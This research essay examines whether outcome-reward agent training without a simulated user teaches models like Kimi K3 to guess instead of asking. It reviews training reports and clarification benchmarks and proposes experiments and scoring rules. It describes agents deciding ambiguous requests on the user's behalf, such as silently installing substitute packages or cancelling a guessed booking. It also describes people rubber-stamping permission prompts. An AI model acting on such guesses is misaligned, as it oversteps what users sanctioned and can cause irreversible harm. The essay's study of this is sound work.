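The simulated user doesn't solve everything. As in τ-bench, asking for approval before a correct purchase earns nothing extra.

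GLM-4.5 therefore received mixed training signals about asking. To estimate the overall effect, a reader would need the share of training tasks with a simulated user, which the report doesn't give. Zhipu also trained some of these skills in separate expert models and then trained the main model on the experts' outputs, which makes the effect even harder to estimate.

Zhipu also repeated the cycle of imitation and reinforcement learning. After a round of reinforcement learning, it replaced the original example runs with the improved model's runs, trained on those, and started reinforcement learning again on harder tasks. This is a sensible way to save computing power, but it can also entrench a habit. If the improved model has stopped asking questions, the new examples will contain few questions to imitate.

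### DeepSeek-V3.2: complete requests and no described user

DeepSeek publishes the size of each group of training tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2*:

| Type of task | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | 59% |
| Fixing code | 24,667 | 29% |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | 7% |
| General tasks in invented environments | 4,417 | 5% |

The report describes no simulated user for any of these. The prompts come from the internet or from language models, not from real users' conversations. For code, DeepSeek kept only issues with a reasonable description, which probably removed many that a programmer would have asked about.

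The general tasks are "hard to solve but easy to verify". In DeepSeek's example, a traveller wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. On the second day, the rules for restaurants and attraction tickets depend on whether that night's hotel is expensive, mid-range or cheap. A real customer would probably leave out most of these details, and a good travel agent would ask about them. DeepSeek's request already includes them, so the model can practise planning but has little reason to ask questions.

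DeepSeek also dropped any general task that its model failed in all 100 attempts, which is reasonable because an unsolvable task teaches the model nothing. But if a developer applied the same filter to ambiguous tasks with no user to ask, the filter would remove the tasks where guessing never works and keep those where it sometimes does.

DeepSeek's report has some evidence on how the choice of training tasks affects τ²-bench scores. After imitation training, DeepSeek trained the model further on the general tasks alone, and its τ²-bench score rose substantially. An earlier model whose reinforcement learning covered only search and code showed no such improvement. *GLM-4.5* reports that training on search and code improved general tool use, but the two companies may have measured different skills.

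This result weakens the simplest version of the argument about benchmarks. DeepSeek says it didn't use the environments and tools from its tool-use benchmarks in reinforcement learning, so a rising τ²-bench score isn't evidence that a model trained on the benchmark. If training without a user had stopped the model from asking questions, its τ²-bench score should have collapsed, because the model isn't told at the start what the customer wants. DeepSeek reports no gain from search and code training, but it doesn't mention a collapse either.

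The final model has the opposite fault in one respect. DeepSeek found that it often checks its own work more than necessary, which makes some runs too long to fit in its context window. This is consistent with the rewards, since checking a file can increase the model's reward, but asking a question that nobody will answer cannot.

### Moonshot's statement about Kimi K3

When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it listed "excessive proactiveness" as one of three limitations. The other two were that the model can become unstable if a harness doesn't return all of its earlier reasoning, and that using it is noticeably less satisfying than using Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

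Moonshot says Kimi K3's training emphasized long, challenging tasks, so when the model meets a minor problem or an ambiguous request during a task, it "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf". Moonshot advises developers who need an agent to stay within clear limits to state them in the system prompt (the harness's standing instructions) or in AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents.

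The statement covers two kinds of behavior. In the first, an agent runs into a minor problem, such as a missing software package, and might install a different one without saying so. That can be annoying, but the agent may have understood the user's goal. In the second, an agent decides what an ambiguous request means without checking with the user. Moonshot doesn't say how often either happens.

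Developers rarely name this fault in their own models and link it to training. Moonshot's explanation is credible because the company had little to gain from the admission and knows the training far better than anyone outside. But the announcement includes no experiment comparing versions of the model with more and less training on long tasks.

| Claim about Kimi K3 | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It sometimes makes unexpected decisions for the user | Moonshot states this |
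| Its training emphasized long, hard tasks | Moonshot states this |
| The emphasis caused the behavior | Moonshot states this without an experiment |
| The long tasks had nobody to answer questions | Inferred |
| Moonshot emphasized long tasks to raise benchmark scores | Inferred |

Other descriptions of the training support the second row. The abstract of the Moonshot AI technical report presents reinforcement learning as a way to make work on long tasks reliable. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary, adds that Moonshot trained nine "teacher" models, covering general, agentic and coding work at three levels of reasoning effort, and then combined their abilities in one model. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated computer environments) for training and evaluation. These figures show how much Moonshot invested in autonomous work, but not what the agent could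 do when a request was unclear.

Long tasks would plausibly discourage asking more than short ones do. Suppose an unanswered question ends the run, and the agent stops to ask at 5% of the points where something is slightly unclear. It would get through a short task with five such points without asking in 77% of attempts (0.95⁵), but through a long task with 50 in only 8% (0.95⁵⁰). Even an agent that rarely asks would fail most long tasks, so an outcome reward would strongly discourage asking. If a simulated user answered, the agent could carry on and the effect would disappear.

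Task length alone doesn't explain the behavior. On a month-long project with a client who answers email, a good consultant asks many questions. The important factor is whether the training tasks included someone like that client, and Moonshot doesn't specify this in its statement.

A developer might emphasize long tasks in training only because its customers want large software projects finished, without aiming at a leaderboard. Many of the benchmarks on the Kimi K3 card involve long tasks without a user, so this training would probably raise those scores whether or not Moonshot intended it.

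The question matters more for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had much more post-training than Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's summary of the method covers faster infrastructure and checks on the quality of the training environments, but not what earned reward or whether a user was present. The extra training could have made the model more likely to decide things for the user, or it could have fixed the problem, so testing is needed to tell whether Kimi K3's limitation applies to its successor.

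### Other possible causes

A model can learn to guess by imitation, before reinforcement learning begins. For *GLM-4.5*, Zhipu had existing language models generate example runs and kept only the successful ones. If those models rarely asked questions, GLM-4.5 would have learned to do the same.

Filtering the examples can have the same effect as an outcome reward. If nobody answers in the eight-attempt example, only the three right guesses pass the filter. The share of runs with a question falls from 25% to zero, and the model is trained only on successful guesses. If a simulated customer answers, five runs pass and two of them contain a question, so the share rises to 40%. Zhipu used simulated users for some of its examples, so its filter didn't necessarily remove questions.

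For Kimi K3, imitation of another company's model seems less likely to be the main cause. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, all nine teacher models were Moonshot's own. The final model could have inherited the habit from them, but they had also been through reinforcement learning, so the source would still be Moonshot's own training. The commentary doesn't rule out that earlier example runs from other models also contributed.

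A harness can include a prompt that tells the model to keep going, as OpenAI's persistence instruction for GPT-4.1 does. A user might then blame the model for behavior that comes from the product. Moonshot advises adding limits to the system prompt, which suggests that instructions can at least reduce the problem. But even if an instruction helps, that doesn't show that a missing or badly written one caused the problem.

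Prompts can also shape a model during training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* includes a prompt that tells the model to call its Python tool early and to prefer running code over reasoning in words. This suits the programming exercise in the example, where running code harms nobody and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's wishes, but it would be a poor habit with tools that cancel flights. DeepSeek doesn't report whether the habit carried over to other tools, and one prompt for programming exercises is weak evidence that it would.

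**Demand for autonomy.** Many customers want an agent that works alone for hours. Moonshot AI advertises that Kimi K3 designed a small chip in a single 48-hour autonomous run. Someone who starts a job at seven in the evening doesn't want to find at nine the next morning that the agent stopped after ten minutes with a question. (They also don't want 14 hours of work based on a wrong guess, but that is harder to show in an advertisement.)

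Customer demand is the hardest explanation to separate from the influence of benchmarks, because it could have shaped both the benchmarks and the training. Customers want long jobs done without supervision, so researchers build benchmarks for such jobs and developers train models to do them. Benchmarks and training would then resemble each other even if neither caused the other. Demand can affect the model only through training or prompts, so it could explain why Moonshot emphasized long tasks without contradicting Moonshot's own account of the effects of that emphasis.

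Training on long tasks is the most directly supported of these causes for Kimi K3, because the developer names it. The effect of an outcome reward without a user is a strong inference from the arithmetic. The claim that leaderboards motivated the training is much weaker, since customer demand explains the choice at least as well.

Outsiders can check the prompt explanation by running the downloaded model without the developer's system prompt. If it still makes decisions for the user, the product's instructions aren't the whole cause. To separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning, a tester needs a copy of the model saved between those two stages. Moonshot released copies of Kimi K2 from before and after post-training, but a tester can't tell from those two which stage changed the model's behavior. Developers often have the intermediate copy. DeepSeek used one to measure how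 reinforcement learning changed its τ²-bench score, and it could measure the change in the model's ask rate the same way.

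## Testing whether a model acts without checking

A training report can show that the model could not earn reward by asking questions, but not what the model learned from that. Anyone who can run the model can find out by giving it tasks with a missing fact and seeing whether it asks. Several research groups built such tests in 2026, and most of their methods work on any open-weight model.

### Building the test

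The basic test compares how a model handles two versions of the same task, one complete and one with a fact missing. For the airline customer with two bookings, the complete request might be "cancel my Friday flight to Lisbon" and the incomplete one "cancel my booking".

1. Choose tasks that the model can do when it has all the facts. If it fails the complete version, a failure on the incomplete one isn't evidence of guessing.
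2. Remove one fact that the result depends on and that only the user knows.
3. Give the model a way to ask, with a simulated user who knows the fact.
4. Run both versions several times in the same harness.
5. Record how often the model asks, when it first asks, whether the question concerns the missing fact, and whether the run succeeds.

The right answer should vary between tasks. If the customer always means the refundable booking, a model that always cancels refundable bookings will seem to understand the customer. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, similarly makes the user's wish differ from the app's default where possible, so that an agent rarely succeeds by accepting the default.

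*LHAW* automates the second step. A language model splits an instruction into separate facts and gives each fact two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, one for how badly the task needs it (criticality) and one for how easily an agent could guess it (guessability). The facts to remove first are those with the highest value of

criticality × (1 − guessability).

These scores are estimates, so *LHAW* also runs agents on the incomplete tasks and sorts the gaps by their consequences. The last column of the table below adds what a tester should expect from a good agent.

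| What happens in the trials | Type of gap | A good agent |
|---|---|---|
| Every trial fails | Outcome-critical | Asks |
| Some trials succeed, but they don't all end in the same state | Divergent | Usually asks |
| Every trial succeeds | Benign | Goes ahead |
| Every trial reaches the same result, which satisfies the shortened request | New task | (*LHAW* drops the task) |

The last row covers cases such as "find all users between 18 and 34". Removing the ages leaves "find all users", which is still clear but means something different.

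Sorting the gaps helps a tester judge roughly how often a model should ask. Of *LHAW*'s 100 incomplete coding tasks, 35 have benign gaps, so a model that asked in every run would ask too often. But the sorting needs many trials. If agents guess a missing fact correctly a third of the time, three trials will all fail about 30% of the time (⅔ cubed), and the gap will look outcome-critical.

*LHAW* found that agents often made a confident wrong assumption when given a vague phrase such as "the file", but sometimes noticed when the detail was missing altogether. A good test includes both vague and missing details.

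### Four controls

To measure how often a model asks questions by default, a tester should tell it that it can reach the user, without encouraging or discouraging questions. *LHAW* ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same 100 tool-use tasks, three times each, with different descriptions of the user. The model asked 124 questions when the prompt described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, 186 with the original prompt, and 266 when the prompt described a user waiting to answer and told it not to guess. A tool for asking questions is also a hint, so its description should be neutral, and the tester should also count questions the model asks in ordinary messages.

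The user's own request can have the same effect. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play 44 people and rewrite 74 web tasks in their words. Agents asked a question in 78% of the runs where the person wanted to review an action first, but in only 16% of those where the person told the agent to act. The 16% is the better measure of the agents' default, because the 78% mostly shows that they followed instructions.

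**A user who knows the answer.** The simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* had the original instruction, but 78% of their answers added details that weren't in it, and 9% contradicted the task. In one case, agents sensibly asked which year a request referred to. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, so every run failed.

Li and colleagues also made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question in every run. Its average task completion barely changed on the rewritten requests, from 43.4% to 42.1%. For tasks that required an action, completion on the original requests, which had no missing information, fell from 58.3% to 47.2% because the simulated user made up new conditions and the agent followed them. This is weak evidence against asking in general, since a real customer usually knows which flight to cancel. *LHAW* avoids much of the problem by having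 its simulated user answer only questions about the removed facts and leave everything else to the agent's judgment.

GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of the rewritten requests for information. It asked almost as often (21.1%) in the original requests, which weren't missing anything, so most of its questions were probably not a response to missing information. The 21.1% figure is rough because it represents only 8 of 38 runs. On tasks that required an action, its ask rate rose from 25.0% for the original requests to 53.5% for the rewritten ones.

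The fact missing from a test's instructions should be one that the agent can't find for itself. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something the project turned out to need. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been worked out from the project itself. A test shouldn't penalize an agent for working out such a detail without asking.

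### The same model, two very different ask rates

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the timing study, reused some of *LHAW*'s tasks. In one part, three models had a tool for asking the user, and each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with incomplete instructions from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company. The table compares their ask rates with *LHAW*'s.

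| Model | *LHAW*, tool use (%) | *LHAW*, coding (%) | *LHAW*, office tasks (%) | Gulati and colleagues, office tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 81 | 87 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 11 | 79 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 0 | 32 | 0 |

The models rank in the same order in every column, which suggests that some are more inclined to ask than others. But the rates vary widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of *LHAW*'s office runs and in 23% of those in the timing study, though both sets of tasks came from the same source. The timing study used fewer base tasks and a different protocol, but it isn't clear which difference caused the gap. An ask rate for a new model is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also runs a familiar model in the same set-up.

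More of the gaps in coding tasks were benign, but that can't explain the drop from 79% to 11% on those tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the incomplete coding tasks at least once in three tries, whether or not it had the option to ask. GPT-5.2 asked much more often, and its solve rate rose from 69% without the option to 91% with it. Asking could therefore improve results, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly didn't ask.

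However, more questions don't always lead to a larger gain. On the tool-use tasks, both models gained 32 percentage points when questions were allowed, but GPT-5.2 used more than twice as many as the other model.

### When the question comes

To test how much timing matters, Gulati and colleagues removed the tool for asking and supplied the missing fact themselves at a set point in each run. They defined these points relative to the average length of a run with complete instructions. The figures below give the share of tool-use tasks that an agent solved at least once in three tries.

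| When the agent learned the fact | Missing goal (%) | Missing data source (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80 | 57 |
| 10% of the way through | 78 | 46 |
| 30% | 50 | 36 |
| 50% | 44 | 36 |
| 70% | 39 | 32 |
| 90% | 39 | 25 |
| Never | 40 | 33 |

An agent that doesn't know what it is supposed to produce should ask almost immediately, because most of the benefit of the answer is gone by 30% of the way through the task. An answer about a missing data source loses its value more slowly, perhaps because the agent can explore in the meantime. The samples are small, with 18 combinations of model and task for goals and 28 for data sources.

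The paper's coding results contradict the stronger claim in its abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer at all. Agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through solved 71% of the coding tasks, compared with 46% for those that never learned it.

When the models chose for themselves, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked at 50%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that this is much too late for questions about goals. This is plausible but relies on results from other tasks. They recorded these questions on office tasks, where learning the goal early didn't help because models rarely finished even with complete instructions.

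The percentage of a run that passes before the agent asks is also a crude measure of whether it asked in time. The airline's agent can spend the first 80% of a run looking up bookings and fare rules and still ask which booking to cancel before doing any harm. If it cancels a booking early in the run and then asks, the question is too late to be useful. A tester should therefore record whether the agent asked before the first action that depended on the missing fact.

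### Gaps that appear during the work

In most of these tests, a careful reader could spot the gap in the request. Real gaps often appear after the agent starts work, as when it looks up "my booking" and finds two. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks with gaps of this kind, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Each task has three to five obstacles, called blockers. For example, one task is to find the number of "quick pit stops" in racing data, but neither the request nor the database defines "quick".

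To confirm that the agent has to start working before it can see most of the blockers, the team removed Claude Opus 4.6's access to the databases and let it ask questions based on the written request alone. The share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A test that counts only questions asked before the first action would miss most of the blockers this model can find.

The agent asks through a tool, which gives the missing information if the question concerns a blocker and otherwise returns the words "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues score the questions with three figures:

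- Precision = relevant questions / all questions
- Recall = blockers resolved / all blockers
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent resolves four of them but asks 50 questions, only four of which are relevant. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. Ask-F1 can't be used on a complete task, which has no blockers, so a tester still needs the plain ask rate there.

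The success rates in the table are for at least one success in three tries.

| Model | Tasks | Success with all facts (%) | Success when it has to ask (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Ask-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Databases | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Databases | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Databases | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
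| GPT-5.3-Codex | Databases | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |

The success rate falls partly because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. An agent that finds each of four blockers 61% of the time, independently, would find all four in about 14% of attempts. With three attempts per task, it would find all four at least once on about 36% of tasks, which is close to Claude Opus 4.6's 39.3% on the database tasks. Recall is therefore a better measure than success rate of how often a model notices a gap.

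The models also failed for different reasons. The GPT models usually didn't notice that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed, wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, and answered anyway. An ask rate doesn't distinguish between these failures, so it's worth reading the reasoning in a sample of the runs where the model didn't ask.

### One harness can change the ranking

AM-Bench, in which Huang and colleagues varied what a task leaves out, is especially useful for open-weight models because it ran all five models in all four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. The table gives the ask rates on the six incomplete versions of each task. The last column is the average of the first three harnesses.

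| Model | Codex (%) | NanoBot (%) | OpenClaw (%) | NullClaw (%) | All four (%) | Without NullClaw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.9 | 13.4 | 3.0 | 47.3 | 18.2 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.6 | 9.5 | 8.7 | 33.0 | 15.9 | 10.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 5.9 | 32.1 | 15.0 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1 | 9.6 | 19.4 | 10.5 | 13.2 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

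All three open-weight models ask more than both closed ones on the four-harness average, but only because of NullClaw, where their ask rates are about three to five times GPT-5.6 Sol's and more than three times Luna's. Without NullClaw, GPT-5.6 Sol asks the most and the open-weight models fall between the two GPT models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in one harness and 3.0% in another, so results from only one of them would be very misleading.

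Agents were much more likely to ask what they should produce than what they were allowed to do. They asked in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, but in only 5.8% when the restrictions were ambiguous and 4.9% when they were missing. A missing restriction is hard to notice, so the 4.9% isn't a serious criticism of the agents. The 5.8% is more worrying because the agent could see that a restriction existed.

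Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much an answer would have helped. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same model's success rate on the complete version of the task. For tasks with missing goals, this raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. The estimate optimistically assumes that one reply would supply everything the agent needed.

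### Do open-weight models ask less than closed ones?

*PersonaCUABench* has the widest comparison, with nine models run in one harness. The open-weight models include Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen 3.8 27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. The ask rates below are for the rewritten requests.

| Model | Ask rate, finding information (%) | Ask rate, taking an action (%) | Questions about something the user left out (%) |
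|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0 | 53.5 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8 | 49.3 | 27 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6 | 40.3 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.0 | 31.2 | 42 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3 | 27.1 | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6 | 22.9 | 36 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3 | 16.7 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 6.4 | 33 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 33 |

Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked in more than 5% of the information tasks, even though people left out the most in those tasks. The four open-weight models asked less than those two, but on the action tasks they asked more than two other closed models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6.

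GPT-6 Astra's lead also looks smaller given what it asked about. About 24 of its 158 questions concerned something the user had left out, compared with about 27 of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 65. Across all nine models, 53% of the questions were about something the user had already said.

It isn't clear from this study whether asking helped. Li and colleagues compared runs of the same task in which a model asked a question with runs in which it didn't. Four models did better when they asked, and five did worse. Kimi K3 did better by 16 percentage points and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash worse by 24, but each comparison covers fewer than 20 tasks, and the simulated users' unreliable answers affect every comparison.

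*iPrefBench* gives a cleaner measure, because it distinguishes between details the agent can infer from the user's history and details only the user knows. Its 130 tasks take place on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. When the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in past reservations but has to ask about the time and the number of people. Recall here is the share of the details known only to the user that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of the agent's requests that obtained a new detail of this kind.

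| Model | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Details known only to the user that it got right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.2 | 65.8 | 51.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.7 | 60.4 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 25.7 | 60.4 | 33.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.9 | 77.1 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21.2 | 70.6 | 29.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 15.9 | 75.0 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 10.6 | 70.6 | 21.1 |

Kimi K3 asked about only 15.9% of these details, which fits Moonshot's warning that the model makes decisions on the user's behalf. However, it got 39.3% of them right. The two columns may average over tasks differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of its guesses were correct. Judged by results alone, Kimi K3 would seem to check about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which asked about roughly 50% more details.

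In these studies, how often a model asks seems to depend more on its developer and harness than on whether its weights are open. Some open-weight models ask very little, as DeepSeek-v4 did in Ji and colleagues' tests, but Google's small, closed Gemini models asked less than most open-weight models in the same tests. The studies therefore don't support a general claim that open-weight models ask less.

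### Before and after agent training

Comparing finished models can't show whether agent training made them guess. Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 differ in their data, size, example runs and rewards, and any of these could affect how often they ask. The most useful test would compare one model before and after training on agent tasks with an outcome reward. None of the studies above does this. Trinh and colleagues did test a model before and after training, but they rewarded it for asking good questions, so their results don't show whether an outcome reward makes a model guess.

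Open weights make the experiment possible for outsiders. A tester could take an open-weight model that already follows instructions and asks at least occasionally, make three copies, and train each with the same outcome reward for the same number of steps:

- **Copy A** trains on complete tasks, with nobody to ask.
- **Copy B** trains on the same tasks with a fact missing from some of them, and still has nobody to ask.
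- **Copy C** trains on the same tasks as copy B, but a simulated user answers its questions.

The tester would then run the original model and all three copies on new pairs of complete and incomplete tasks, with the controls described earlier and in at least two harnesses. Suppose the original asks in 40% of incomplete tasks and 10% of complete ones. These invented results show how to interpret the outcome:

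| Ask rate, incomplete tasks | Ask rate, complete tasks | Which copies | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 15% | Falls to 4% | A and B, but not C | Training with nobody to ask made the model guess |
| Falls to 15% | Falls to 4% | B only | The model learned to guess from incomplete tasks |
| Falls to 15% | Falls to 4% | All three | Something else in the training reduced asking |
| Stays at 40% | Falls to 4% | Any | The model learned to skip needless questions |
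| Stays at 40% | Stays at 10% | All three | The training had no visible effect on asking |

Copy A is the most important because a lot of agent training probably looks like its training, since DeepSeek and the makers of coding benchmarks both try to remove unclear tasks. If copy A's ask rate fell on incomplete tasks, the model would have carried over a habit from tasks where it had no reason to ask. That would be strong evidence that training for these benchmarks can teach a model to act without checking by default. If copy A only stopped asking needless questions, the concern would be much weaker, and developers could fix most of the problem by removing ambiguous tasks from training or adding a user to them.

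The experiment doesn't need a huge model. Trinh and colleagues used Qwen3 32B and 120 training tasks in each of two fields. The test set should have more than 120 tasks. With 200 incomplete tasks and one run of each, a fall in the ask rate from 20% to 10% is about 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. With 50 tasks, the same fall is only 1.4 standard errors. The tester should also repeat the training with different random seeds, since two copies of a model trained in the same way can behave differently.

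A quicker comparison, which needs no training, would be to run Kimi K3 and its further-trained successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the same pairs of tasks in the same harness. If Kimi K3.1 Pro asked less often when a fact was missing, the extra training would be the likely cause, though the test couldn't show which part of it was responsible. If it asked more often, Moonshot may have fixed the fault it admitted in Kimi K3, and the large gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would have come without more guessing.

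## Changing the score, the training or the instructions so that checking pays

People who deploy an agent can change its instructions, as Moonshot AI advises for Kimi K3, even though they can't change how its developer trained it.

In *LHAW*'s tool-use tests, a short note about the user changed how many questions Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked. The table also shows how much asking helped. When it couldn't ask, the model completed 39.3% of the tasks' checkpoints on average.

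| Note about the user | Questions asked | Gain in checkpoints completed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
| Doing other work, but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting to answer, don't guess | 266 | 25.6 |

Additional questions helped this model much less when it was already asking more of them. Compared with no note, the "very busy" note reduced the number of questions by 62 and lowered the score by 6.6 points, while the "waiting" note added 80 questions and raised the score by only 2.3 points.

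A deployer can probably do better by naming the actions that matter. An instruction such as "If more than one booking fits the request, ask which one before cancelling" should prevent the worst mistakes without making the agent ask about seat preferences.

Instructions are less reliable for small models. Li and colleagues, who train models to clarify unclear requests, first tried prompting Qwen2.5-7B on questions about financial reports. When the prompt let the model choose between asking and answering, it asked for clarification on 41.0% of the clear questions but only 32.9% of the ambiguous ones. A prompt that made it ask every time lowered its answer score from 0.312 to 0.177, on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger models can do better, as Liu and Han found when they told Gemma-4-31B to ask about incomplete requests.

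### Requiring approval

A deployer can also have the harness hold certain tool calls until a person approves them. This works even if the model never asks a question, but the person has to read the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve every command gradually stop paying attention.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment it describes, 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

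The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. But the decline within sessions is a good reason to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo.

The information in an approval request may also affect whether the person catches a mistake. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to object to, but they also show what the agent has assumed. For example, a customer who could easily approve "Cancel booking 4471?" by mistake has a chance to notice a wrong guess if the agent writes "You have two bookings, and I plan to cancel the refundable one."

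### Re-scoring two agents

A benchmark's designers can reward checking in every model that developers test on it. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 80 of them complete and 20 missing a detail that only the customer knows. Two equally skilled hypothetical agents each get 90% of complete tasks right when they carry them out. The guesser never asks, and guesses missing details correctly half the time. The asker asks in 16 of the 20 incomplete tasks, but also asks needlessly in 10 of the complete ones.

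Under the old rule, a right result scores 1 and everything else scores 0. Nobody answers questions, so a question ends the run.

Under the new rule, a simulated customer replies. A right result still scores 1, an honest stop scores 0, a wrong act scores −1, and each question subtracts 0.05. The customer can answer 15 of the asker's 16 useful questions, and the asker then succeeds in 12 of those 15 tasks. In the 16th task, the customer doesn't know the answer, so the asker stops and says so.

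| | Guesser, either rule | Asker, old rule | Asker, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete tasks | 72 right, 8 wrong | 63 right, 7 wrong, 10 ended by a question | 72 right, 8 wrong |
| Incomplete tasks | 10 right, 10 wrong | 2 right, 2 wrong, 16 ended by a question | 14 right, 5 wrong, 1 honest stop |
| Questions | 0 | 26 | 26 |

The old rule gives the guesser 82 points and the asker 65. The new rule reverses the order:

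- Guesser: 82 − 18 = 64
- Asker: 86 − 13 − (26 × 0.05) = 71.7

Applying the changes separately shows what each one does:

| Rule | Guesser | Asker |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 82 | 65 |
| Wrong acts lose a point, but nobody answers | 64 | 56 |
| Customer answers and questions cost 0.05, but wrong acts lose nothing | 82 | 84.7 |
| All the changes | 64 | 71.7 |

A one-point penalty isn't enough to put the asker ahead without a customer who answers. With a customer, the asker leads narrowly even without the penalty, but only if at least 12 of its 16 questions get useful answers. The penalty lowers that number to three, provided the agent stops when it gets no useful answer.

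The penalty for asking a question also has to be set carefully. With no penalty, a third agent that asks one question in every task, and succeeds as often as the asker after an answer, would score 75.4, ahead of the asker's 73. With a penalty of 0.05 per question it falls just behind, by 70.4 to 71.7, and at 0.10 it trails by 5 points. A benchmark with no penalty could therefore end up rewarding needless questions to the customer instead of guesses.

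No single penalty suits every use, so the benchmark should also publish the parts of the score separately. Both agents get 72 of the 80 complete tasks right when somebody answers. The guesser acts on a guess in all 20 incomplete tasks and the asker in only 4, but the asker asks the customer an unnecessary question in 10 complete tasks. A company that runs jobs overnight and one that cancels flights could reasonably choose different agents from these results.

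### Simulated customers who are too helpful

These scores depend on how well the simulated customer imitates a real one. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

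The simulated customers were more cooperative than people and tended to give more details at once. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. When a customer volunteers the booking number, the agent doesn't have to ask for it, so a test with such customers can overstate how well an agent finds out what it needs to know.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' success rates on τ-bench's shop tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. That is more than the asker's 7.7-point lead in the example, so the same model would have to simulate the customer for both agents.

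Telling the simulator to behave more like a person may not be enough. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds.

### Rewarding good questions in training

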